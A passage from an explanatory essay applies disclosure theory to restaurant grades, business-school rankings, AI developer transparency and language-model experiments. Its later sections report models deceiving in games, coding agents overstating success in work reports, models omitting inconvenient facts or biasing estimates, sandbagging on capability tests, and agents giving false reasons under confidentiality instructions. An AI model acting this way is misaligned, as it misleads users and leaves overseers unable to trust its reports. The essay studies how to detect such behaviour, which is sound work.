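|---|---|---|
| Restaurant posts its certificate | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Restaurant posts nothing | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Silence makes the review matter more. After a good review, the diner assumes that a silent restaurant is probably one of the best, and after a bad one he assumes that it probably couldn't get a certificate. If a restaurant's quality is 0.95, its owner can expect an average estimate of 0.81 if she stays silent and 0.70 if she posts the certificate, so she stays silent. If its quality is 0.5, she can expect 0.32 from silence and 0.62 from posting, so she posts. The proof of full disclosure fails here because the best restaurants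 can prove only that their quality is at least 0.4, which mediocre ones can prove too.

The same example has an equilibrium in which every restaurant that can post a certificate does so, and another in which none does. In the second, diners assume that any restaurant that posts a certificate only just qualified for it, so even restaurants that would gain if everyone posted don't post. Harbaugh and To pointed out that a legal duty to disclose can then help the senders, because obeying the law doesn't make them look anxious.

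A harder or finer standard also removes the problem. Suppose a good review has probability *q* instead of *q*³. If nobody posts, the diner estimates quality at 2/3 after a good review and 1/3 after a bad one, so a restaurant of quality *q* gets an average estimate of 1/3 + *q*/3. A restaurant that barely meets a standard of *s* can get at least *s* by posting, even from the most suspicious diner. When *s* is above ½, this is more than it gets by staying silent, so restaurants won't all stay silent. With two certificates, at 0.4 and 0.6, every restaurant that qualifies for either one posts the best it has. Maricopa gave a single letter to all scores in the A range, a standard coarse enough to allow countersignaling.

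Countersignaling explains only a small part of the silence there, however. It can account for the 7-percentage-point gap between the top and bottom of the A range, but restaurants near the bottom had the most to gain from posting an A, and a third of them didn't post one either. Perhaps their owners thought few diners would look at the card.

Evidence from San Francisco suggests that the effect of disclosure depends greatly on where the information appears. Dai and Luca (2018) found in *Digitizing Disclosure* that when the city's hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones.

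Business schools show the same pattern at the top. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic disclosure*, recorded which rankings 240 MBA programs displayed on their websites. Top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Schools that did poorly in the *U.S. News* ranking were more likely to advertise certification by the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, so they showed whichever evidence made them look better.

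This fits countersignaling, but there may be a simpler explanation. Anyone can look up a school's rank, and most applicants already know which schools are famous. If applicants learn nothing new from the ranking, a top school neither gains nor loses by leaving it off its website. Countersignaling in the strict sense requires that silence improve applicants' opinion of the school, and a record of what schools display can't show that.

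Leaving a ranking off a website is also different from not being in the ranking at all. Chris Moos of Oxford's Saïd Business School recently studied the second case, using data on where applicants sent their scores from the GMAT, an admissions test, as he explained in *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings* (2026). According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), prospective students don't necessarily hold a school's absence from a ranking against it. These applicants aren't necessarily naive, because a school that is missing from a ranking may have no rank to hide.

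Academic titles are a purer example because using one is free. Harbaugh and To checked the voicemail greetings and course syllabi of economists with doctorates in 26 departments in one American state. At universities with doctoral programs, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at universities without them. The difference was even greater on syllabi, where 1 of 124 used a title at universities with doctoral programs and 29 of 70 did at the others. Missing evidence can't explain the difference either, since everyone in the sample had a doctorate. But people may copy their colleagues, so the comparison doesn't prove that each person who left out the title was trying to look more impressive.

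### What AI developers publish about their models

AI developers also decide how much to reveal about their products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main *foundation model*, a large model that can serve many purposes. The questions cover how the company built the model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition.

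| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how customers use their models and how that use affects the economy.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised their original criteria for the first time in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. They also scored different companies. Without the newcomers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, the 2025 average would be about 49, so these four account for almost half of the fall. But several companies in both editions also scored lower. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37, while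 Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6.

The rise in 2024 suggests that companies had been silent at least partly because nobody had asked them for the information. For the first edition, the researchers looked for information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked each company for a report, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of this was hardly bad news, such as a statement that a company hadn't used human labor to create its training data.

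The index gives a silent developer the same score whatever the reason for its silence. A company may say nothing about its model's economic effects because it has never measured them. It may know exactly what is in its training data but fear that a list would help competitors or lead to lawsuits (Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion). It may also be hiding something embarrassing.

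A company's past disclosures sometimes make one of these reasons unlikely. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, along with the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it didn't. It could presumably still measure these things, so it probably didn't lack the evidence. It may still have had a new commercial reason to withhold it.

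No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being especially capable. In the basic theory, a developer with little overlap should prove it to gain an advantage over the rest. Developers may not have done so because they all have substantial overlap, because proof is too expensive or would reveal too much other information, or because customers wouldn't reward it.

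Business customers may demand more disclosure than ordinary users do. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. On the questions about how companies built their models, the four companies with mainly business customers got about five times as many points on average as the others. We would expect this if attentive buyers bring about disclosure, but companies that sell to businesses may also differ in other ways.

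Five of the best-known developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Less famous companies disclosed more, which could be a sign of countersignaling. The index measures only whether a company has published information, so testing that explanation would require a separate measure of how favorable the withheld facts are.

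### Why the same silence can have different causes

The simple models in earlier sections assume that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, each of the three explanations below can account for exactly one sender in five staying silent.

| Reason for silence | What makes 20% of senders silent | Average quality of silent senders | Receivers' average estimate of them |
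|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is costly | A cost of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Some senders have no evidence | 4% have none | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Some receivers are naive | 25% are naive | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A researcher couldn't tell these markets apart from the disclosure rate alone. Data on the quality of silent senders would help to identify missing evidence, because senders without evidence can be of any quality, while in the other two markets nobody above 0.2 is silent. But countersignaling also produces high-quality silent senders, so the researcher would then have to check whether the best senders had evidence and whether receivers had another way to recognize them. In Maricopa both were true, so the case for countersignaling is stronger there than in most markets.

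Disclosure costs and naive receivers keep the same senders silent, so telling the two explanations apart requires data on what receivers believe. Price changes after a new duty to disclose can provide this indirectly. If cost was the reason for silence, the average price of formerly silent products should stay at 0.10, with some prices rising and others falling. If naive buyers were the reason, the average should fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The duty mainly adds to sellers' costs in the first case but stops buyers from overpaying in the second, so the two cases call for different policies.

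This comparison works only if the duty to disclose changes nothing else. In Los Angeles, inspection scores rose after the grade cards appeared, because restaurants cleaned their kitchens, inspectors became more lenient, or both. A restaurant's revenue after the change therefore depended partly on a grade it might not have received before, so it does not directly show what diners believed about the restaurant when it had no card.

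## Experiments with language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play both sides of a disclosure game. Researchers who run such a game know all the information the sender had, so they can compare it with what the sender showed and what the receiver then believed, which market data rarely allow. According to *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), such games already take place outside the laboratory, since hospitals use models to write insurance claims and insurers use models to screen them.

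### A game with checkable and uncheckable claims

An insurance claim usually mixes hard evidence, such as a test result, with claims that can't be verified, such as how bad the pain is. Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to model this mix. The sender knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them, such as how complete a car's service record is, but not the other half, such as how comfortable the ride is. The sender makes as many claims as it likes and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can then pay for a few checks, some of them unreliable, before it estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

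The sender pays for each claim. For some attributes, it earns more when the receiver's estimate is higher, and for others, when the estimate is correct. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing from persuasion in that round. Both models are given these rules and each other's objectives.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model played both sender and receiver in three settings: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. Every sender-receiver pairing played 90 rounds at each game size.

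Their measure of *omission* adds up the weights of the attributes that the sender didn't mention. The weights reflect how much each attribute matters to the payoff and add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 means that the sender left out half of what mattered. Their measure of *pessimism* compares the receiver's estimate *a* of each omitted attribute with its average value *μ*, using the receiver's weights *w*:

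pessimism = sum of *w* · (*μ* − *a*) over all omitted attributes.

A naive receiver, who fills each gap with the average, scores 0, while one who suspects that the sender is hiding low values scores above 0.

| Model | Omission as sender, 12 attributes | Omission as sender, 24 attributes | Pessimism as receiver, 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
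| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

In the larger game, senders left out at least half of what mattered, yet pessimism scores were between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini. Overall, these receivers treated a missing attribute as an average one, though a score near 0 could also result from estimates that were too high for some attributes and too low for others.

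Receivers in the smaller game were somewhat suspicious, but it's harder to say how much, because that depends on how the attributes were scaled. If attributes average 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, a receiver who filled every gap with 0 would have scored the maximum, about 0.55. Grok's 0.10 is less than a fifth of that. But if the researchers rescaled the attributes to run from 0 to 1, as they did for the payoffs, the maximum would be only about 0.14, and Grok would have been quite skeptical.

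Filling every gap with 0 would have been a mistake anyway, because making claims reduced the sender's payoff. In the larger game, GPT-5-mini's claims covered about 46 percent of what mattered and reduced its payoff by 0.13, or about 0.28 per unit of weight. A claim was therefore worth making only if it raised the receiver's estimate by more than about 28 percent of the range. In Jovanovic's model with a disclosure cost of 0.28, the average quality of silent senders is 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is below the overall average of 0.5 but well above 0. Even that estimate may be too harsh for MixTalk, since silence isn't bad news about an attribute that the sender wants the receiver to estimate correctly. The right amount of pessimism is therefore between none and the maximum, and Mahmud and colleagues did not calculate it.

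The receivers' payoffs mostly depended on how much they spent on checks. In the smaller game, accuracy ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, while payoffs ranged from −0.20 to 0.56. GPT-4.1-mini was as accurate as GPT-5-mini but spent 1.03 on checks, while GPT-5-mini spent 0.28. When the researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute, its checking costs in the larger game fell by about 19 percent and its payoff rose by about 6 percent. The advice did not cover how to interpret an omission.

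Gemini omitted the most and earned the least as a sender in the smaller game. Receivers may have punished its silence, but omission alone doesn't explain the result. A judge model rated Gemini's statements about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while every other sender scored above 3.8. GPT-4.1-mini omitted just as much as Gemini, never misstated an attribute and earned a little more.

The senders also left things out partly because they were instructed to maximize their payoff and to give plausible reasons for omissions, such as privacy or information that wasn't available yet. They always had the information, so when they said it wasn't available yet, they were falsely claiming to have no evidence. The experiment shows how well models can use such excuses when instructed to, but not how often they would use them otherwise.

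### Always verified, sometimes verified, never verified

To see how much the rules mattered, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok, as sender, and GPT-5-mini, as receiver, play two more versions of the game. In one, claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, and Grok misstated attributes much more often. In the other, the receiver automatically learned the true value of any attribute the sender disclosed. False claims about checkable attributes mostly disappeared, and Grok instead disclosed favorable attributes and left out the rest. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate when it couldn't check anything.

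The sender's omissions fit the theory, which predicts omission when lying is impossible and disclosure has a cost. The receiver's behavior fits less well, because GPT-5-mini became more pessimistic about omitted attributes as claims became harder to check. In theory, a missing attribute should be most suspicious when the sender can prove good news, and no worse a sign than a claim when the sender can offer only cheap talk. The pessimism looks more like general distrust than an inference about why the sender was silent, though the result comes from only one pair of models.

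*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a similar failure to reason from incentives. Its experiments concern experts, such as mechanics, who know which repair a customer needs. If a mechanic makes the same profit on every repair, he gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, so a customer can infer that his advice is probably honest. Customers played by GPT-5.1 still avoided such experts. When the game had several rounds, they responded mainly to prices, and the experts got away with widespread fraud. The models were generally much less successful at establishing cooperation than people had been in comparable one-round experiments.

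The models tested in MixTalk were mostly small or fast versions available in early 2026, and more capable ones have since replaced them. The results also come from a single game with particular costs and prompts, and MixTalk doesn't cover every kind of omission. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, points out that no benchmark explicitly tests whether a model strategically conceals where its information came from. For example, a model might not mention that it made up a figure, because admitting this would make its argument less persuasive.

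### Honest warnings that receivers doubt

Receivers can also lose by being too suspicious. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger and more recent models in a game in which the informed player can tell the others what it knows but can't prove it. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where anyone who enters loses a point. A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, two players who share one get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. One player knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone is informed.

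If all four players avoid the death room, at least two of them have to share a food room. If one player enters the death room, each of the others can have a food room to itself. The informed player can therefore gain by keeping quiet. It could also gain by calling a food room the death room and then taking the food room itself, so the others have some reason to doubt a warning.

In 392 games, the informed player behaved deceptively 73 percent of the time, under a broad definition that includes leaving the others uninformed. Casey and colleagues used the label "Withheld" when the informed player stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent another player to the death room. Grok 4.6 did this in 69 percent of its games as the informed player. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually went further and proposed the death room to another player. The prompt told the informed player that its knowledge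 was secret and asked all players to maximize their scores, so models might behave differently in ordinary work.

In the 79 games where the informed player was honest, 44 percent of the players who voiced doubts about its warning entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those who didn't. Some of this difference could reflect which models tend to be doubtful, but the gap was also large within some models. Grok 4.6 entered 92 percent of the time when it had voiced doubts and 39 percent when it hadn't. These doubts were mostly misplaced, since only one of the 392 games was classified as involving a false statement about a room's safety or about what the informed player knew.

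The researchers then repeated the experiment but told all four players that one of them knew which room was the death room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90 percent to 0. When the informed player was honest, somebody else entered the death room in 0.4 percent of games, or one game in 229, down from 88 percent.

In terms of Dye's model, the announcement removed the receivers' doubt about whether anyone had information. They still didn't know who had it, and the transcripts suggest they pressed each other for it more often. In 39 games the informed player, usually Grok 4.6, responded by denying that it knew anything. Knowing that somebody is informed therefore doesn't rule out a false claim of ignorance, but in this game it made honest warnings much more effective.

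The form of a warning may also affect whether receivers believe it. Casey and colleagues tried to make a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in two ways, by adjusting its internal activity while it ran and by giving it extra training. At its strongest setting, the adjustment produced fairly long warnings, and 4 percent of receivers voiced doubts about them. The extra training produced short warnings, and 37 percent of receivers voiced doubts. At least one receiver entered the death room in 22 percent of games with the trained model and in none with the adjusted one. The researchers did not vary warning length separately, so something else about the models may explain the difference.

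Models that doubt an honest warning can still be misled by selected evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true posts to suggest a rumor, and 12 of 14 models accepted the rumor more than 65 percent of the time.

### Disclosure when the evidence might leak

An investor won't pay for an idea without hearing it, but could copy it after hearing it, so an inventor may hesitate to describe it. In one proposed solution, both sides send AI agents into a secure computing environment that deletes everything they said if they don't reach a deal, so the inventor's agent can describe the invention in full. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested a similar environment for conditional disclosure.

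A language model can't observe which machine it is running on, so it has to rely on its prompt. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models responded to different evidence that they were in a secure environment. In each of 2,000 runs, a model acted for an inventor and answered an investor's question about one of ten inventions. In some runs the model could call a tool that was supposed to verify the environment. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything.

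| What the inventor's model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment isn't secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

An unverified statement that the environment was secure increased disclosure by almost half. Adding a successful check made little difference on average because it raised disclosure in some models and lowered it in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16 and GPT-4o's also fell by about 70 percent. Three of the ten models disclosed less after the check passed than with the unverified statement alone.

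A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40 to 99 percent. On average, the models also disclosed less after a failed check than when the prompt simply said the environment wasn't secure. Bottazzi and Park thought the failed check acted as a warning. Disclosing less could be a sensible response, because a failed check suggests that whoever described the environment as secure was mistaken or lying.

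In the economic model behind the experiment, the inventor should disclose everything if the environment is secure and nothing if it isn't. The language models' averages of 0.47 and 0.30 are far from both. An investor would learn little about an invention from such an agent's silence, because the silence would depend largely on which language model the inventor was using and how that model interpreted the security check.

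None of the models was in a secure environment, and the check was simulated. Outsiders can't read conversations in a real secure environment, so the researchers couldn't have scored them. They also assumed that a model that disclosed more was more confident in the environment's security, but a model might disclose less because the prompt drew its attention to confidentiality.

### Traces of a hidden word

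A sender can also leak information while trying to hide it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. The same model then read two stories and guessed which one it had written with that word as the secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The secret word never appeared in a story, but it often influenced what the model wrote. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In other runs, the researchers told the model to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader might associate with the secret. Given this instruction and the secret "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed.

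The table shows how often guessers were right. For the last column, the researchers told the guessers to look for conspicuous absences and topics the author seemed to be avoiding.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Told to avoid all associations; guesser looks for absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
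| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% |

When models tried to avoid all associations with the secret, most guessers did much worse than chance, because the resulting story looked less like the secret than an unrelated story did. A guesser who knew this could choose the story that looked less like the secret, and would be right about 73 percent of the time for Llama and 91 percent for GPT-5.4. Telling guessers to look for absences helped less, bringing only Opus and Grok above chance. A receiver can therefore learn something from what a sender avoids, but needs to know how the sender avoids it.

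Even then, the guesser had a much easier task than most receivers, because it knew the secret word and only had to match it to one of two stories. When guessers had 20 attempts to name the secret without any options, avoiding all associations with it worked well. They found the word in only 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 of 210 when the author was told only not to reveal it.

Short jokes didn't reveal the secret word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke couldn't show which of those 11 words it had. The smallest models, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, showed no detectable leakage in their stories either, while a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 84 percent.

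*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) studies a board game in which players have to decide how much to reveal, as the sender does in a disclosure game, while also keeping a secret. All the players except one, called the chameleon, know a secret word from a list. Each player says one word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the others choose the wrong player, or if it is identified but can guess the secret word. The others therefore have to show one another that they know the word without giving it away.

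In games with four players and 16 possible words, players using GPT-5 identified the chameleon 64 percent of the time but never won, because the chameleon, also GPT-5, always worked out the word. If they had ignored the secret word and always voted for the first player, they would have won about 23 percent of the time (¼ · 15/16), when that player was the chameleon and then guessed wrong. Karabag and colleagues found that telling models to conceal more had little effect. Directly adjusting a model's internal activity did make it conceal more, and it then won more often.

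### Models as stand-ins for people

Some economists have proposed using language models instead of human participants because they are much cheaper. The five-number disclosure game would be a natural test of this idea, but nobody appears to have published a replication with models.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews results from other games and finds that models often give typical human answers but vary much less than people do. In one comparison, a model's answers were, on average, more probable under the distribution of human answers than people's own answers were. A model can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, a random person's answer has an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model that always answers A scores 0.6, even though it never gives the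 answer that 40 percent of people choose.

The missing variation matters for disclosure because receivers in the five-number game seemed to be a mix of naive and skeptical people. A model that always gave the average guess could predict how much senders would disclose without reproducing the difference between receivers who make large mistakes and those who make almost none.

Researchers can try to add the variation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had models act as a court and judge evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. Without special instructions, large models updated their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, which people often fail to do. The researchers then gave the models equations that describe human biases, such as sticking too closely to an earlier belief.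 Large models could follow the equations fairly well, but small ones needed extra training.

A naive receiver is an extreme case of sticking to an earlier belief, so the same method might produce a simulated population with a chosen share of naive receivers. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. They changed the order in which the simulated court saw the evidence but eventually showed it everything, so it never had to decide what missing evidence meant.

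## Questioning an AI system that may hold back evidence

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, whether the change it just made works. The agent may have run the project's tests, and it chooses what to report. The developer reads the report and decides whether to rely on the change. The agent is therefore the sender in a disclosure game, and the developer is the receiver. Let the test result be the share of tests passed, which, as in the earlier example, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the agent's training or instructions lead it to try to make the developer expect a high share.

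The developer can safely assume the worst about a missing result only if the six assumptions behind the proof of full disclosure hold. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on AI systems, but we can only reason about others from the theory.

### What the questioner can check

"All tests pass" is cheap talk, because an agent can write it whether or not it ran any tests. A log of the test run is hard evidence, as long as software outside the agent's control writes it. Code that the developer can run himself is also hard evidence, as is a mathematical proof that a proof checker accepts.

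Statements that coding agents make without evidence are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with records of what the agents had done. In 37 percent of the reports, at least one claim was contradicted or unsupported by the records. Of 339 claims in the study that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69 percent overstated how well the work had succeeded.

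Hard evidence can also be genuine without supporting the claim. In one of their cases, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to a different place from the one the user had asked for, and reported "Done". In another, an agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined an older version. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others drew conclusions the agents weren't authorized to draw. A passing test proves something only about the version and conditions it covered, so the developer needs to know those too.

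Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many successful checks a person who can't check everything needs before accepting a model's claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all its requirements, but it fails one in five. If the organizer checks 14 requirements at random, he misses every failure with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent. If the schedule fails only one requirement in a hundred, that probability rises to 87 percent. The calculation requires the organizer to choose what to check, because the model could pick only requirements that the schedule meets. Zhang and colleagues also account for human error, so each extra check adds a chance that the person will wrongly reject a true claim.

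Another model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a work report, the record of the agent's work and guidance on the usual kinds of error. It found 87 percent of the unsupported claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported. When they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. But this method starts from what the agent claimed, so it would miss a failed test that the agent never mentioned, unless the failure contradicted something else in the report.

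### Whether the system has the evidence

An agent that reports no test result may not have run any tests. If the developer thinks it 50 percent likely that the agent ran them, the threshold formula for missing evidence gives 0.41, so the agent can gain by hiding any result below that. If records make him 99 percent sure that the agent ran them, the threshold falls to 0.09. A list of the commands the agent ran is therefore useful even without their output. It also helps an agent that ran no tests, because the developer can see this and keep his estimate at 0.5. These figures are inference, since they assume that agents respond to incentives as the model predicts.

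*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) shows how to use such a list. It compares a coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Someone who saw only the final message could not tell that it left out a destructive command.

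A command log can't settle what a model knows about its own answer. A model that gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt may not have noticed the error. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) investigated this in *Honesty Is a Race* by training a small model on logic puzzles with rewards that led it to say a conclusion followed from the premises when it didn't. After the model had stopped giving the true answer, the researchers could still recover it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The model's false answers therefore didn't show that it lacked the information. The researchers could check the probe because they knew the answer to every puzzle, which a questioner usually doesn't.

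### Which answer the system prefers

Skepticism about missing test results makes sense because the developer knows which way the agent wants to push his estimate. The results of *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, fit this assumption. In two of its tasks, nine final reports contained claims that the records didn't support, and all nine said the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer should spend more time checking reports of success than reports of failure.

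Agents can also withhold evidence for reasons other than making their own work look good. In one part of *Low-Cost Assays*, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The missing evidence would have made the user look wrong and had little to do with the quality of the agent's work, so a user who suspected the agent only of exaggerating its own success would have missed the omission.

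A questioner may find it even harder to guess which answer the system prefers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias toward their own maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

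In another task, the user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate until it reached 36 million, just under the 40 million limit for the good cause, repeatedly calling its estimate honest as it did so. Many of the biases in these experiments were small, and some of the tasks were artificial. But a user who doesn't know which answer a model is biased toward can't tell which facts that bias might lead it to omit.

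Betley and colleagues detected the bias by changing only the detail that should not have mattered, such as the company's name, and comparing the answers. A questioner can do the same in separate conversations.

### Proof of capability works in one direction

An AI system can prove that it is capable by performing well, but it can also perform badly on purpose to look incapable, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might do this after being told that its developer will not release it if it scores too high.

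Suppose a system's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the system can perform at any level up to its capability. If every system wants to look capable, each performs as well as it can, because no weaker system can match it. If every system wants to look incapable, a weak system can't set itself apart, because a stronger one could do anything it does. The only evidence it could give an evaluator that it can't solve a problem is a failure, and any system can fail, so the chain of disclosure never starts.

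In Hagenbach and colleagues' terms, a poor performance has a worst-case type, which is the most capable system that might have given it. But a weak system has no message that rules out stronger ones, so their second condition fails. An evaluator who assumed the worst would conclude that every weak system was fully capable. If all systems want to look incapable, his best estimate of a system's capability is 0.5, the same as before the test.

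Suppose that most systems want to look capable, but a few sandbag, or hide their capability. The evaluator can trust strong performances, but poor ones come from both weak systems and sandbagging ones. He can use the same equation as for senders who may have no evidence, replacing the share without evidence with the share of systems that sandbag. If one system in a hundred sandbags, he should estimate a capability of 0.09 for every system that performs below 0.09, and about one in ten of those systems is sandbagging. That estimate is right on average, but it offers little reassurance if the capability is dangerous, because the sandbagging systems may have any level of it.

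This inference from the theory suggests that an evaluator who needs to rule out a dangerous capability has to look beyond the test score, for example at how the same system performs on related tasks where it has no reason to hold back.

### Confidentiality and uniform refusal

An agent may also stay silent because its instructions require it. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which four employees let personal AI agents divide up the work. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague named Bob, who had harassed them. Only one of the two employees could avoid him. The agent running the discussion kept asking any agent that turned down a task what the actual obstacle was.

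The table shows results for seven open-weight models at three levels of instruction, with 140 agents at each level. An agent counted as misdirecting the others if it made no false claim but presented a true fact as though it were the real reason.

| Instruction about private information | Revealed the preference | Made a false claim | Misdirected | Didn't mislead anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
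| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Confidentiality instructions stopped agents from revealing the preference, but agents often gave misleading reasons instead. With the general instruction, 28 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob misled nobody, mostly by refusing to give a reason even when pressed. Adding an instruction never to lie did not significantly reduce false claims or misdirection. The results come from a single scenario in which other agents always pressed for reasons, so they don't show how much the pressure contributed.

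Refusing to explain can also give a secret away. In this company, an agent whose employee was happy to work with Bob could take the task, so refusing to discuss it would point to a private reason. To avoid this, an agent would have to refuse whether or not it had anything to hide. People call this a *Glomar response*, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the US Central Intelligence Agency used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the ship, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

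Suppose one user in ten has a secret. If an AI agent declines to answer only when its user has a secret, anyone who hears it decline knows that the user has one. If agents for half of the other users also decline, the probability of a secret after a refusal falls to 18 percent. If every agent declines, that probability stays at 10 percent, so the questioner learns nothing from the refusal.

A policy of refusing to answer is hard to maintain because users with nothing to hide would often gain by having their agents say so and show the evidence. Each disclosure makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious, and the policy unravels. Human institutions prevent this with rules that bind everyone. An AI company could do the same by training or instructing its model, before the facts are known, to refuse in every conversation. A questioner who knows about the rule should then keep his earlier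 estimate, because refusal no longer depends on what the agent knows. No experiment described here tests such a rule. The rule would also hide faults as well as secrets, so the company should limit it to subjects such as other people's private messages and exclude test results.

### Training that rewards admissions

Penalizing an agent for admitting a fault gives it a reason to hide bad results. Suppose a rater who expects complete reports subtracts 0.2 from the score whenever an agent admits to a result below 0.5. If this penalty is the disclosure cost in the model of costly disclosure, the agent will hide every result below 0.4. Several research groups have tried to reverse this incentive by rewarding admissions.

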